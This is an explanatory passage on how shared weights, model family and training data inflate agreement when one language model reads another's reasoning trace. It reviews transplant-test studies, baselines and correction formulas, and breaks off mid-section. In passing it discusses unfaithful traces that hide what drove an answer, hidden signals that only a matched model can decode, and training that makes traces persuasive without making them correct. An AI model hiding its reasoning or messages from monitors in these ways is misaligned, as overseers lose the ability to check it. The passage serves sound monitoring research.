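# How shared weights, model family and training data inflate agreement when one model reads another's reasoning

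## What it means when a second model reaches the same answer from the same reasoning

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many models now write out reasoning, called a chain of thought or a trace, before they give a final answer. People who oversee these models would like to rely on traces because a page of English is far easier to inspect than billions of numerical weights.

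That only works if a trace makes sense to someone other than the model that produced it. A common way to find out is to give the trace to a second model and see which answer it reaches. We call this the transplant test. The model that produced the trace is the writer, and the model that receives it is the reader. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) uses the terms sender and receiver, while *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses provider and receiver.

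When one model reads another's reasoning and reaches the same answer, their agreement is often not enough to show that the reasoning was clear. It is weaker evidence when the models are related, whether they share weights, belong to one developer's line of releases (a model family), or learned from much the same text. Related models can agree because they have the same tendencies and make the same errors.

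### A worked question

Suppose a tester gives the writer this question: "A baker packs rolls in small bags of six and large bags of ten. Anna buys four bags and takes home 32 rolls. How many of her bags are large?" The writer produces the following trace and then answers "two".

> If all four bags were small, Anna would have 24 rolls. She has 32, which is 8 more. Swapping a small bag for a large one adds 4 rolls. So the number of large bags is 8 divided by 4.

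The tester now gives the reader the question and the trace, but not the writer's answer, and asks for a solution. The reader also answers "two", so the tester records a match and moves on to the next question.

The tester wants to learn whether a reader other than the author can recover the answer from the text. Researchers have different reasons for testing this. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) start from the idea that a useful explanation should lead a new reader to the conclusion its author intended. They ask whether a trace captures something about the problem or only the quirks of one model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) are partly concerned with oversight, where a weaker model has to check a stronger one and can hardly do so if it cannot follow the reasoning.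 Aggarwal and colleagues are concerned with applications that pass text from model to model, where a flaw in one model's reasoning can lead another to a wrong answer.

The usual score is agreement, the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues call this verifiability and define it as |Q_agree| / |Q| × 100, where Q is the set of all questions and Q_agree is the set on which the reader's answer matches the writer's. Roytburg and colleagues instead take only traces from questions the writer answered correctly and record how often the reader reaches the correct answer.

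A reader's agreement score and accuracy score can differ when the writer makes a mistake. Suppose the writer had put 20 rolls in its first line instead of 24. It would then have found 12 extra rolls, divided by 4 and answered "three". A reader that follows the trace to "three" agrees with the writer but gets the question wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues consider such cases more informative than those where both models are right. If both answer "two", each may have known the answer independently. A reader is unlikely to arrive at "three" alone, so one that gives this answer has probably taken it from the text.

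When two models have nothing in common, a shared wrong answer is good evidence that the second model took its answer from the first model's trace. The evidence is weaker when the models are related. If both tend to make the same arithmetic errors, the second might have given the same wrong answer without seeing the trace. The tester can attribute the answer to the trace only by knowing what the second model answers without it.

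### Five ways to arrive at "two"

There are at least five possible reasons why the reader answered "two", and the tester is hoping for only one of them, that the text explains the solution. In that case, the reader takes the surplus of 8 rolls from the trace and divides it by the 4 rolls that each swap adds. Any competent model could do the same, whoever built it, and so could a patient human. Even a partial trace can set up a promising approach and leave the reader to finish the job, which Cheng and colleagues describe as scaffolding.

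Another possibility is answer leakage, where the trace states the answer. If the trace had ended with "so two of the bags are large", the second model could have copied the number and ignored everything before it. In the extreme case the trace contains only the answer, and Roytburg and colleagues remark that most people would not count "the answer is 5" as a reasoning trace.

The reader might also have answered "two" without the trace, since the bakery question is easy and many models would solve it on their own. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe this problem in a forerunner of the transplant test, where an observer tries to predict a model's output from the input and the model's explanation. They point out that a correct prediction does not reflect the quality of the explanation if the observer could have guessed the output from the input alone,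 or if the explanation restates the output. They object to counting such predictions in the explanation's favor. They do not consider leakage itself a fault in an explanation, since people's own explanations often give the answer away.

Shared notation and shared habits are harder to spot. If the writer had produced only "4S = 24, +8, sw +4", a reader trained on similar shorthand might take "sw" for a swap and carry on, while a reader without that training could not follow it. If a trace in full sentences left out the line about swapping, a reader whose training data contained many solutions of this type might fill the gap correctly, because it has the same routine for such puzzles as the writer. In both cases the trace supplies part of the reasoning, and the reader fills in the rest using notation or habits it shares with the writer. The tester cannot assume that a different model, or a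 human overseer, shares them too. Pal and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that success with model readers may not carry over to people if the models share a bias towards a particular explanation.

Finally, the text may carry a signal that only a matched reader can use, meaning one that has what the signal requires, such as the writer's weights or an agreed code. The signal might be in the punctuation or the choice between two synonyms, and the visible argument about bags and rolls might play no part in how the reader reaches its answer.

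Several of these can contribute to agreement on the same question, and the agreement score combines them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the transfer of reasoning between models is "not a single phenomenon". They list extracting an answer, continuing from a scaffold, and relying on the reader's own competence, which overlaps with the list above. But their list does not separately identify what the two models have in common, which is the main concern when writer and reader are related.

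Relatedness affects some of the five causes of agreement more than others. A clear explanation should help an unrelated model as well as a related one, and any model can copy a stated answer. Shared notation and hidden signals favour related models almost by definition. Answers that the reader would have given anyway fall somewhere in between. Easy questions lead any two models to the same answer, but related models may also give the same answer to hard questions, including those that both get wrong. Two related models can therefore have a high agreement score even if no unrelated model could use the trace.

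### Recoverability and faithfulness

If the tester has ruled out every cause of the agreement except a clear explanation, the tester has established recoverability, which means that a reader can get the answer from the text. The text may still lack what researchers call faithfulness, which requires it to reflect how the writer actually reached that answer.

If the bakery question had come with a note saying "my teacher thinks it is two", the writer might settle on "two" because of the note, then compose the argument about swapping bags without mentioning the teacher. A reader who receives the argument without the note could still work out "two" from it, so the answer is recoverable even though the trace is unfaithful. Conversely, a writer might depend on a few terse jottings that no reader can follow. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise note that a faithful trace may fail to transmit its conclusion.

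Recoverability also differs from plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. The paper's example is a system that explains its decisions through a separate component trained on human explanations. These explanations may be very persuasive, but nothing ties them to how the system decided. They could therefore do extremely well on a transplant test without being faithful.

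The most useful formal treatment comes from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, information about the answer flows from P through C to A, with no shortcut from P straight to A. This gives them three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the condition is that little doubt about the answer remains for someone who has the trace.
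- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, so the condition is that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the trace changes the writer's answer.

The three are logically independent. In the teacher's note, the argument about bags is sufficient because it leads to "two", but it is not necessary because the writer would have answered "two" without it.

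A transplant test can only provide evidence about whether a trace is sufficient for the answer. To test whether the trace is necessary, someone has to alter it and see whether the writer's own answer changes, but a transplant test measures only the reader's answer. It is an imperfect test even of sufficiency, because H(A | C) conditions on the trace alone, whereas the reader normally has the question as well and can fall back on solving it. To avoid circularity, Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with an outside model instead of the writer. Using a close relative of the writer would seem to bring some of that circularity back, since it is a separate model but may complete a thought the way the writer would.

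Researchers disagree about how much a trace may omit and still count as faithful. Jia and colleagues require completeness, so a trace that leaves out the teacher's note fails. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is more lenient. It treats an explanation in words as a compressed account that shouldn't be expected to list every influence, and it suggests that some apparent unfaithfulness may be only incompleteness. An observer might reproduce the model's prediction from such a trace even though it omits a cue from the prompt. The tester doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because on either view the reader's success doesn't show whether the note played a part. But the tester should check what goes into the reader's prompt, because a reader that receives the teacher's note may follow it too, and the two models will then agree for a reason that doesn't appear in the trace.

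In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason to test recoverability even if overseers care about faithfulness. Nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace, so faithfulness cannot be measured directly. They instead measure the text's legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output). A trace in a language the user does not know can have full coverage and no legibility. A model reader may follow text that a human cannot, so its success in a transplant test is weak evidence of legibility in their sense.

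The difficulty of the question also matters. A writer may produce its reasoning post hoc, which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define as reasoning that comes after the conclusion is already guaranteed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a related "performative" chain of thought, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Both are more likely on easy questions, such as the bakery question, so Emmons and colleagues restrict their measurements to tasks hard enough that the model has to write out its reasoning to succeed. On such tasks the text is more likely to be part of the computation, which makes recoverability a better, though still indirect, guide to what the writer did.

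### Reading a trace and training on traces

A transplant test can also be confused with distillation. In a transplant test, the trace sits in the reader's prompt next to the question. The reader's weights don't change, and nothing carries over to the next question. In distillation, developers train one model on text that another model produced, which changes the learner's weights.

Aggarwal and colleagues contrast distillation with transplant tests in three ways. Distillation pools many traces, so a single flawed one has little effect, while a reader in a transplant test has only one trace per question. Developers can filter traces before training, but a trace in a prompt may be unfiltered. Distillation also trains the transferred reasoning into the learner.

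Evidence about one process is therefore poor evidence about the other. Suppose a developer trains a small model on thousands of the writer's traces, and the small model later solves the bakery question by counting swaps, without being shown a trace. That shows that training passed on a method, but not that an outsider could have read any particular trace. A pattern too faint to be useful in a single trace might still add up over thousands.

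If the reader model was trained on the writer model's traces before the transplant test, it is no longer independent of the writer. It may have learned the writer's shorthand and usual reasoning steps, even if a different developer built it and gave it an unrelated name.

### The order of the steps

To treat agreement as evidence of clear reasoning, a tester has to address the other explanations in order. Before looking at any scores, the tester works out how closely the models are related, because this determines which readers count as unrelated to the writer. Next, the tester has each reader answer the questions without the writer's reasoning, to measure how often it already agrees with the writer, and checks for traces that give the answer away. The tester then gives the readers the writer's reasoning, in a prompt format that must not favour a reader used to the writer's conventions.

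Comparing related readers with unrelated ones is worthwhile only after that. If the related readers benefit more from the same traces, the tester has another model paraphrase the reasoning and repeats the comparison to see how much of the advantage depended on the wording. The tester also checks separately for a code that only a matched reader can use. Readers trained on the writer's reasoning need to be analyzed separately, since their relationship to the writer comes from their training history and may not show in their names. With these results, the tester can estimate the family effect, which is the extra benefit a reader gets from a trace because the reader and writer are related, after controlling for the writer's quality and the reader's ability.

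## Working out how closely the models are related

Two models can share weights, a family or training data without sharing all three, so a tester should record each in a separate column. A single label such as "different families" does not show whether the models share weights or training data.

### Weights, family and data

To make a language model, a developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Each saved set of weights is a checkpoint. The relation is closest when a checkpoint reads its own trace. The next closest is between two models that different people fine-tuned from the same base, because they started with identical weights that fine-tuning then changed in different ways.

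Most developers who release weights also publish a model card, a page describing the model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the card usually has a "base_model" field that names the model this one was built from. The tester traces each model back through this field to one that was trained from scratch. If the two chains meet, the models share weights.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B match in the family column because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen line. They cannot share all their weights, since one has about four billion and the other 0.6 billion. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cannot either, because the larger has 36 layers and the smaller 24, but OpenAI gave them the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), chat format and style of reasoning training. A shared family is therefore mostly evidence of shared methods.

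Training methods can affect what a model writes. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to the questions given to twelve models and measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted them better than the number of weights did.

The data column needs two entries, one for ordinary web text and one for traces distilled from a common source. Almost any two models are likely to share some web text, but traces from a common source are a much more specific link.

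DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows why starting weights and developer need separate columns. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by taking weights from Llama, Meta's model line, and training them on traces from its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It did the same with weights from Qwen. NVIDIA hosts one of the Qwen versions and describes it as based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Sorting by developer would put the Llama and Qwen versions in one family because they share a brand and a teacher, even though they started from different weights. The tester should record both the weights and the developer, partly because hidden signals that pass through training seem to depend more on shared weights than on a shared brand.

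### What developers disclose

Some developers publish enough information to make the classification easy. In its model card for *OpenThinker-7B* (2025), the OpenThoughts project names the model it started from and the dataset it used, and links to the code that produced the data. Young counts research institute AI2's OLMo models as fully open too, with public data, code and weights.

Many developers release the weights and little else. The card's table of which models come with open weights, data and code lists DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size as having open weights only, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini as having none of the three. Even for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI describes the pretraining data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI gives more detail about its methods, saying that the tokenizer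 extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini and that the reasoning training resembles that of o3. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this how much training text gpt-oss shares with a Qwen model.

A disclosure can also be too brief to use. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron Nano 9B v2 includes the words "Improved using Qwen", which could mean that a Qwen model wrote, filtered or graded some of the training text. Young sorts the twelve models into nine families by developer, so NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B is a family of its own. That grouping is sensible for comparing developers, but in a transplant test with a Qwen writer it would make Nemotron look more independent of Qwen than it may be.

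Each cell in the tester's table needs to allow "yes", "no" or "unknown". For two closed models from the same company, the weights column will usually be "unknown", because the company may have built both on one base without announcing it. A tester who treats "unknown" as "no" can put a related reader in the unrelated group.

### A study with five readers

Pal and colleagues ran one of the most direct transplant tests so far, and their choice of models shows why it is useful to record how closely models are related. They used five reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They took a trace written by one model and put it where each reader model's own reasoning would normally go. For comparison, they also left that space empty or let each model use its own trace.

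Their main questions came from MedCalc-Bench, where each item gives a patient note and asks for a clinical value. They drew 100 items at random and counted two answers as matching only if they were identical. Their measure, which they call consistency, differs slightly from agreement between writer and reader. They gave all the models the same trace and compared the answers of every pair of models, so five models made ten pairs.

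To deal with answer leakage, Pal and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete any sentence that stated the answer and leave the rest word for word. This prevents the crudest form of copying, but a trace can still stop one step short of the answer. The bakery trace ends with "8 divided by 4" and never states the result, so such a filter would leave it unchanged. The filter did lower the smallest reader's accuracy on traces by gpt-oss-20b, from 39% with the full text to 26% after the deletions.

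Average agreement on MedCalc-Bench rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%, and a good part of this was agreement on wrong answers. The paper shows how much only in a chart, but its accuracy figures are enough to calculate a minimum. Two readers cannot both be right more often than the less accurate of them is, and average accuracy never exceeded 41%. So when agreement was 66%, at least 25 percentage points came from pairs giving the same wrong answer. As in the bakery example, matching wrong answers suggest that the readers were using the text.

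The second set of questions, Instruction Induction, produced a smaller rise, from 54% to 62%. In these tasks, a model sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and must write the instruction that connects them, for example "find the shortest item and return its character count". The researchers used 20 such tasks, 12 of them new, with five examples each. They scored answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar two pieces of text are in meaning. Both percentages are therefore degrees of similarity, not shares of identical answers, so this rise can't be compared directly with the first.

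An ensembled trace gave the best result on Instruction Induction, and ensembles also did well on MedCalc-Bench. To build one, two models each propose short candidate sentences, a third picks the one it scores as least surprising, and the process repeats until the trace is complete. This is meant to remove the quirks of any single model. But the models that propose and choose the sentences are also among the five that read the trace, so the text has already been selected to suit some of its readers.

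Pal and colleagues also had fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rate traces for clarity, ease of following and confidence, and rank them from most to least understandable. The study covered ten medical problems with four kinds of trace for each. Traces that produced more agreement among models tended to get better ratings, and agreement tracked the ratings more closely than accuracy did. This trend rests on only four points, one for each kind of trace. The participants also often lacked the medical knowledge to use the traces, so they judged how clear the reasoning seemed and did not try to answer from it, which is closer to measuring plausibility than recoverability.

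In the last experiment, the researchers trained two more models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. They then gave the models' traces to the same five readers. With traces from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training raised agreement among the readers from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%. With traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, agreement rose from 11% to 39% but accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%, so training can apparently make a trace more persuasive to readers without making it more correct.

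### Where the five models came from

Four of the five models belong to the Qwen family, and gpt-oss-20b is the only reader from outside it. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and DAPO-Qwen-32B have Qwen in their names, and QwQ-32B appears under Qwen's own account. OpenThinker-7B's name doesn't mention Qwen, but OpenThoughts describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The two largest models are even more closely related. Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B*, lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base, and *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes reinforcement learning on the same base. The evidence for NVIDIA's small model comes from third parties. A user called stormchaser lists its base as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B-GGUF*, a converted copy of the model. According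 to *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, an overview on a hosting company's site, that base derives from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and reasoning data from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Released by | Starting weights | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | NVIDIA | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by way of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 traces, then reinforcement learning |
| OpenThinker-7B | OpenThoughts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThoughts-114k, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
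| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | Reinforcement learning similar to o3's; data largely undisclosed |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; data not on the card |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | ByteDance and Tsinghua | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on about 17,000 maths problems |

The study's five models, four of them Qwen, form ten pairs, and six of those pairs are Qwen with Qwen. QwQ and DAPO started from the same weights. Nemotron and OpenThinker started from different weights, but both were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The other four Qwen pairs share a model family and, presumably, much of Qwen's pretraining text. Only the four pairs that include gpt-oss have no documented link.

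This matters because the headline figure is an average over pairs. If all ten pairs count equally, an average of 66% could mean 66% for every pair, or 80% for the Qwen pairs and 45% for the pairs with gpt-oss. In the second case, the study would provide much less evidence about whether an outsider can follow the text.

Pal and colleagues do not report agreement for each pair of models, though they note on their project page that results vary significantly with the models involved. In their appendix, they separate pairs that include the model that wrote the trace from pairs that don't, and find more agreement when the writer is included. This compares a model reading its own work with models reading another model's work, so it doesn't show whether models from the same family agree more.

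The appendix does give accuracy for every combination of writer and reader. These are the MedCalc-Bench figures, in percent, with stated answers removed:

| Writer of the trace | Nemotron reads | OpenThinker reads | gpt-oss reads | QwQ reads | DAPO reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
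| gpt-oss | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

Traces affect models from other families as well as related ones. OpenThinker rises from 18% with no trace to 44% with one from gpt-oss, higher than with a trace from either of its large Qwen relatives. But gpt-oss falls from 45% to 24% when it reads Nemotron's weak traces, a larger drop than for QwQ or DAPO.

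Nemotron's results fit a family effect better, since it gains less from gpt-oss (26%) than from QwQ (34%) or DAPO (31%). With the full text, though, the figures are 39%, 41% and 38%. gpt-oss, which the researchers ran at its lowest reasoning setting, may simply leave a small reader more to work out once the answer is removed. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to about five points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

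Accuracy is an imperfect measure of agreement. Two readers can both score 40% by getting different questions right, and gpt-oss might do badly with Nemotron's traces because the text is unfamiliar, without adopting Nemotron's answers.

Other results in the paper also suggest that relatedness does not fully explain the agreement. On Instruction Induction, traces by gpt-oss produced more agreement than those of any other single writer, although four of the five readers were Qwen models. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B began with the lowest agreement of any writer, 11%, although it is the direct parent of one of the readers. The Llama model, which shares no known weights with any reader, began at 25%.

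Sharing weights does not produce much agreement by itself, either. When Pal and colleagues compared each model's usual answer with the one it gave after sampling a fresh trace, the two answers matched on only 20% to about 50% of the MedCalc-Bench questions. Five different models reading the same text agreed more often than one model agreed with itself across two texts. Shared ancestry alone could hardly have produced the 66%, though it may have made the text easier for the Qwen readers to use.

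The paper's basic finding that one model's trace steers other models therefore holds up, including for at least one model from outside its family. But given the lineage table, 66% can't be read as the agreement to expect between unrelated models. Anyone could estimate that agreement by averaging the six Qwen pairs and the four gpt-oss pairs separately, since the code, the data and the weights of all five models are public. A gap between the two averages would still be hard to interpret, because gpt-oss is both the only model from outside the Qwen family and the most accurate of the five on MedCalc-Bench without a trace. Separating the effect of family from that of ability would require more unrelated readers.

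## Measuring what the reader would have answered anyway

Before crediting a trace with any agreement, a tester has to measure how often the reader gives the writer's answer without seeing the trace. Different ways of measuring this can give widely different results.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the reader's answer when it sees only the question. The tester can make the reader answer at once or let it reason first. If it has to answer at once, it will do badly on hard arithmetic, so almost any trace will seem to help, partly because the trace supplies working that the reader had no chance to do.

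The reader's answer after its own reasoning is a stricter baseline than its immediate answer. Suppose a reader matches the writer's answer on 20% of questions when it answers immediately, 60% after its own reasoning and 62% after reading the writer's reasoning. Of the 42-point gain, 40 points come from having some reasoning, and only two depend on whose reasoning it is.

The third baseline is the writer's trace with the answer removed. A tester can delete the sentences that state the answer, as Pal and colleagues did, or cut the trace off just before the answer first appears. Deletion keeps the writer's later checks, but a check such as "2 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 32" still reveals the answer without labeling it as the answer. Cutting the trace off removes all the later checks, including that one.

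Another useful test is to give the reader the answer without any reasoning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) does something similar in tests where one model predicts another's outputs with the help of an explanation. Its baseline "explanation" names only the class that the other model predicted. When the researchers anonymized the task, this baseline beat every explanation method they tested. Without anonymization, the reader's predictions could stay the same whatever explanation it received, apparently because it relied on prior knowledge of the task.

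Hase and colleagues combine these checks in one score. They first see whether an observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, and treat success as a sign of leakage. This sorts the items into a leaking group and a non-leaking group. Within each group they average

1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]

where x is the input, ê the explanation and ŷ the model's output. Each term is 1 if the observer predicts ŷ correctly from the material after the bar, and 0 if not. The final score is the plain average of the two groups, so a large number of leaking explanations can't swamp the rest. A transplant test can use the same calculation with the trace as ê and the writer's answer as ŷ.

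### Why related models agree without a trace

Related models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Picking at random among the wrong options would have given about 13% and 33%.

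Almost every pair beat those chance rates, including pairs with no known connection. So even for those pairs, a shared wrong answer is weaker evidence that the reader used the trace than it first seems.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each link between two models adds to their agreement when the other factors stay fixed. The figures are in percentage points:

| | Hugging Face, both wrong | Hugging Face, all questions | Helm, both wrong | Helm, all questions |
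|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +5.3 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | +6.0 | not available | not available |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.4 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +7.2 |

The columns for all questions come closest to a no-trace baseline, because they count both right and wrong answers and the models answered without reading anyone else's reasoning. On Hugging Face, an otherwise average pair agreed on about 48% of questions if the models shared neither a company nor an architecture, and about 11 points more if they shared both. A related pair could therefore agree that much more often before either model reads a trace. On Helm, though, the company effect is small compared with the effect of accuracy.

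Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. If a tester had entered "unknown" in the weights column for such a pair, the no-trace baseline would still show how often the two models agree when the reader hasn't seen the other's reasoning.

Accurate models also agree because they get many of the same questions right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, and two with 50% accuracy on at least 25%. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. When they applied it to 130 models, mistakes still became more similar as models became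 more capable. They compared each model only with models from other developers, so a shared developer can't explain the trend.

Frontier models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 response pairs, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Among six frontier models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one. Similar ability seems to have mattered more than a shared provider, though Hossain and colleagues say their experiment does not identify the cause.

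The evidence on family is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, among 17 models that handle both images and text. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen models whose training differed only in the random seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Two such models are much more closely related than two that only belong to the same family.

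Two other studies did not find that models from the same family make more similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), about fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, and errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

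Hossain and colleagues also compared correlation within and across families, using ten judges built from five models, one per family, each with two prompts. Correlation was 0.078 lower within families than across them on one dataset and 0.19 higher on another. The within-family pairs appear to be one model under two prompts, so the result is hard to apply to different models from the same family.

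Given this spread, no standard correction for model family would be reliable, so the tester has to measure the baseline for each pair of models on the same questions as the transplant test.

Shared mistakes can also affect grading. Goel and colleagues had models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A tester who has to use a model to grade answers should choose one unrelated to the writer or the reader.

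When a model's lineage is unknown, its ordinary writing may help predict which models share its errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them together, and corrected for how often each character code occurs. Pairs with more shared structure tended to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. The association between distance between texts and shared failure was modest (−0.216), so this measure can't replace a direct baseline.

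### Correcting for the baseline

Once the tester has the baseline, a simple correction gives the share of the possible improvement that the trace achieved:

corrected score = (agreement with trace − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

A score of 0 means the trace did not change how often the reader agrees with the writer, a score of 1 means the reader always agrees after reading the trace, and a negative score means the trace reduced agreement. CAPA has the same form but uses the agreement expected by chance instead of the no-trace baseline.

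The following numbers are invented. One reader is related to the writer and the other is not, and both read the same traces.

| Reader (invented) | Agreement without trace | Agreement with trace | Gain | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5 points | 0.5 |

Out of 200 questions, the related reader agrees with the writer on 80 before reading the trace, and on 60 of the other 120 after reading it. The unrelated reader agrees on 50 before and on 75 of the other 150 after. Each reader switches to the writer's answer on half of the questions where it first disagreed.

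The related reader finishes 7.5 points ahead entirely because its baseline is higher. Subtracting each reader's baseline without dividing by its remaining room to improve would mislead in the other direction. The unrelated reader would then come out 7.5 points ahead, but only because it had more room to improve.

### Limits of the correction

The formula uses only totals, so it can't show which answers changed. The related reader reaches 140 matches out of 200 if it keeps its original 80 and gains 60, or if it loses 20 of the original matches and gains 80. The corrected score is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second the trace changed two thirds of the disagreements into matches. Traces can do this kind of harm, as when Nemotron's traces lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b. The tester should therefore count separately how many disagreements became matches and how many matches became disagreements.

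The correction also assumes that the leftover questions are equally hard for every reader, which may be false. If the related reader already matches the writer on all the easy questions, its answers to the remaining 60% could be harder to change than the unrelated reader's answers to the remaining 75%. The opposite bias is also possible. Physics education researchers use the same formula to measure how much students learn from a course, and *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) found that it favours groups with high starting scores. If the same bias occurs in transplant tests, it would favour related readers. The paper recommends analysing individual results while controlling for the starting score. Here, that would mean modelling each question separately, or comparing the two readers only on questions where neither agreed with the writer beforehand.

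High baselines make the score unstable. If two models already agree on 90 of 100 questions, only ten remain, and a single changed answer moves the corrected score by 0.1. At a baseline of 40%, the same change moves it by less than 0.02. Sampling also adds noise because a model can answer the same question differently between runs. The tester should ask each question several times in every condition and choose questions on which the models don't already agree.

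Wrong answers need a more precise correction than one overall rate, because a question with one very tempting wrong option will draw many models to the same mistake, related or not. Tieman and Markou use the other 36 models in their study to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong answers coincide. They combine that estimate with the error rates of the pair they are testing. In multiple-choice tests, models may also favour certain option positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling the answers between questions while keeping each model's overall pattern of wrong choices, which gives a fairer chance rate than one in three.

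The correction removes only the agreement that existed before the reader saw the trace. It doesn't show whether the remaining agreement comes from clear reasoning, a copied answer or shared notation. Two readers with equal scores may have used the same trace in different ways, and a difference in scores may reflect the readers' abilities rather than their relation to the writer.

### Cutting traces into ten pieces

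Cheng and colleagues come closest to separating copied answers from useful reasoning. They used three stronger models as writers and four weaker ones as readers. Each writer produced one trace per problem, which the researchers cut at sentence boundaries into ten roughly equal pieces. Readers started with none of the trace, then saw the first piece, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace.

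They tested every stage in two ways. In "force-answer" mode, they closed the reasoning after the last piece and asked for the answer immediately. In "free-generation" mode, they left the reasoning open so the reader could continue it. They sampled five answers each time and took the most common one.

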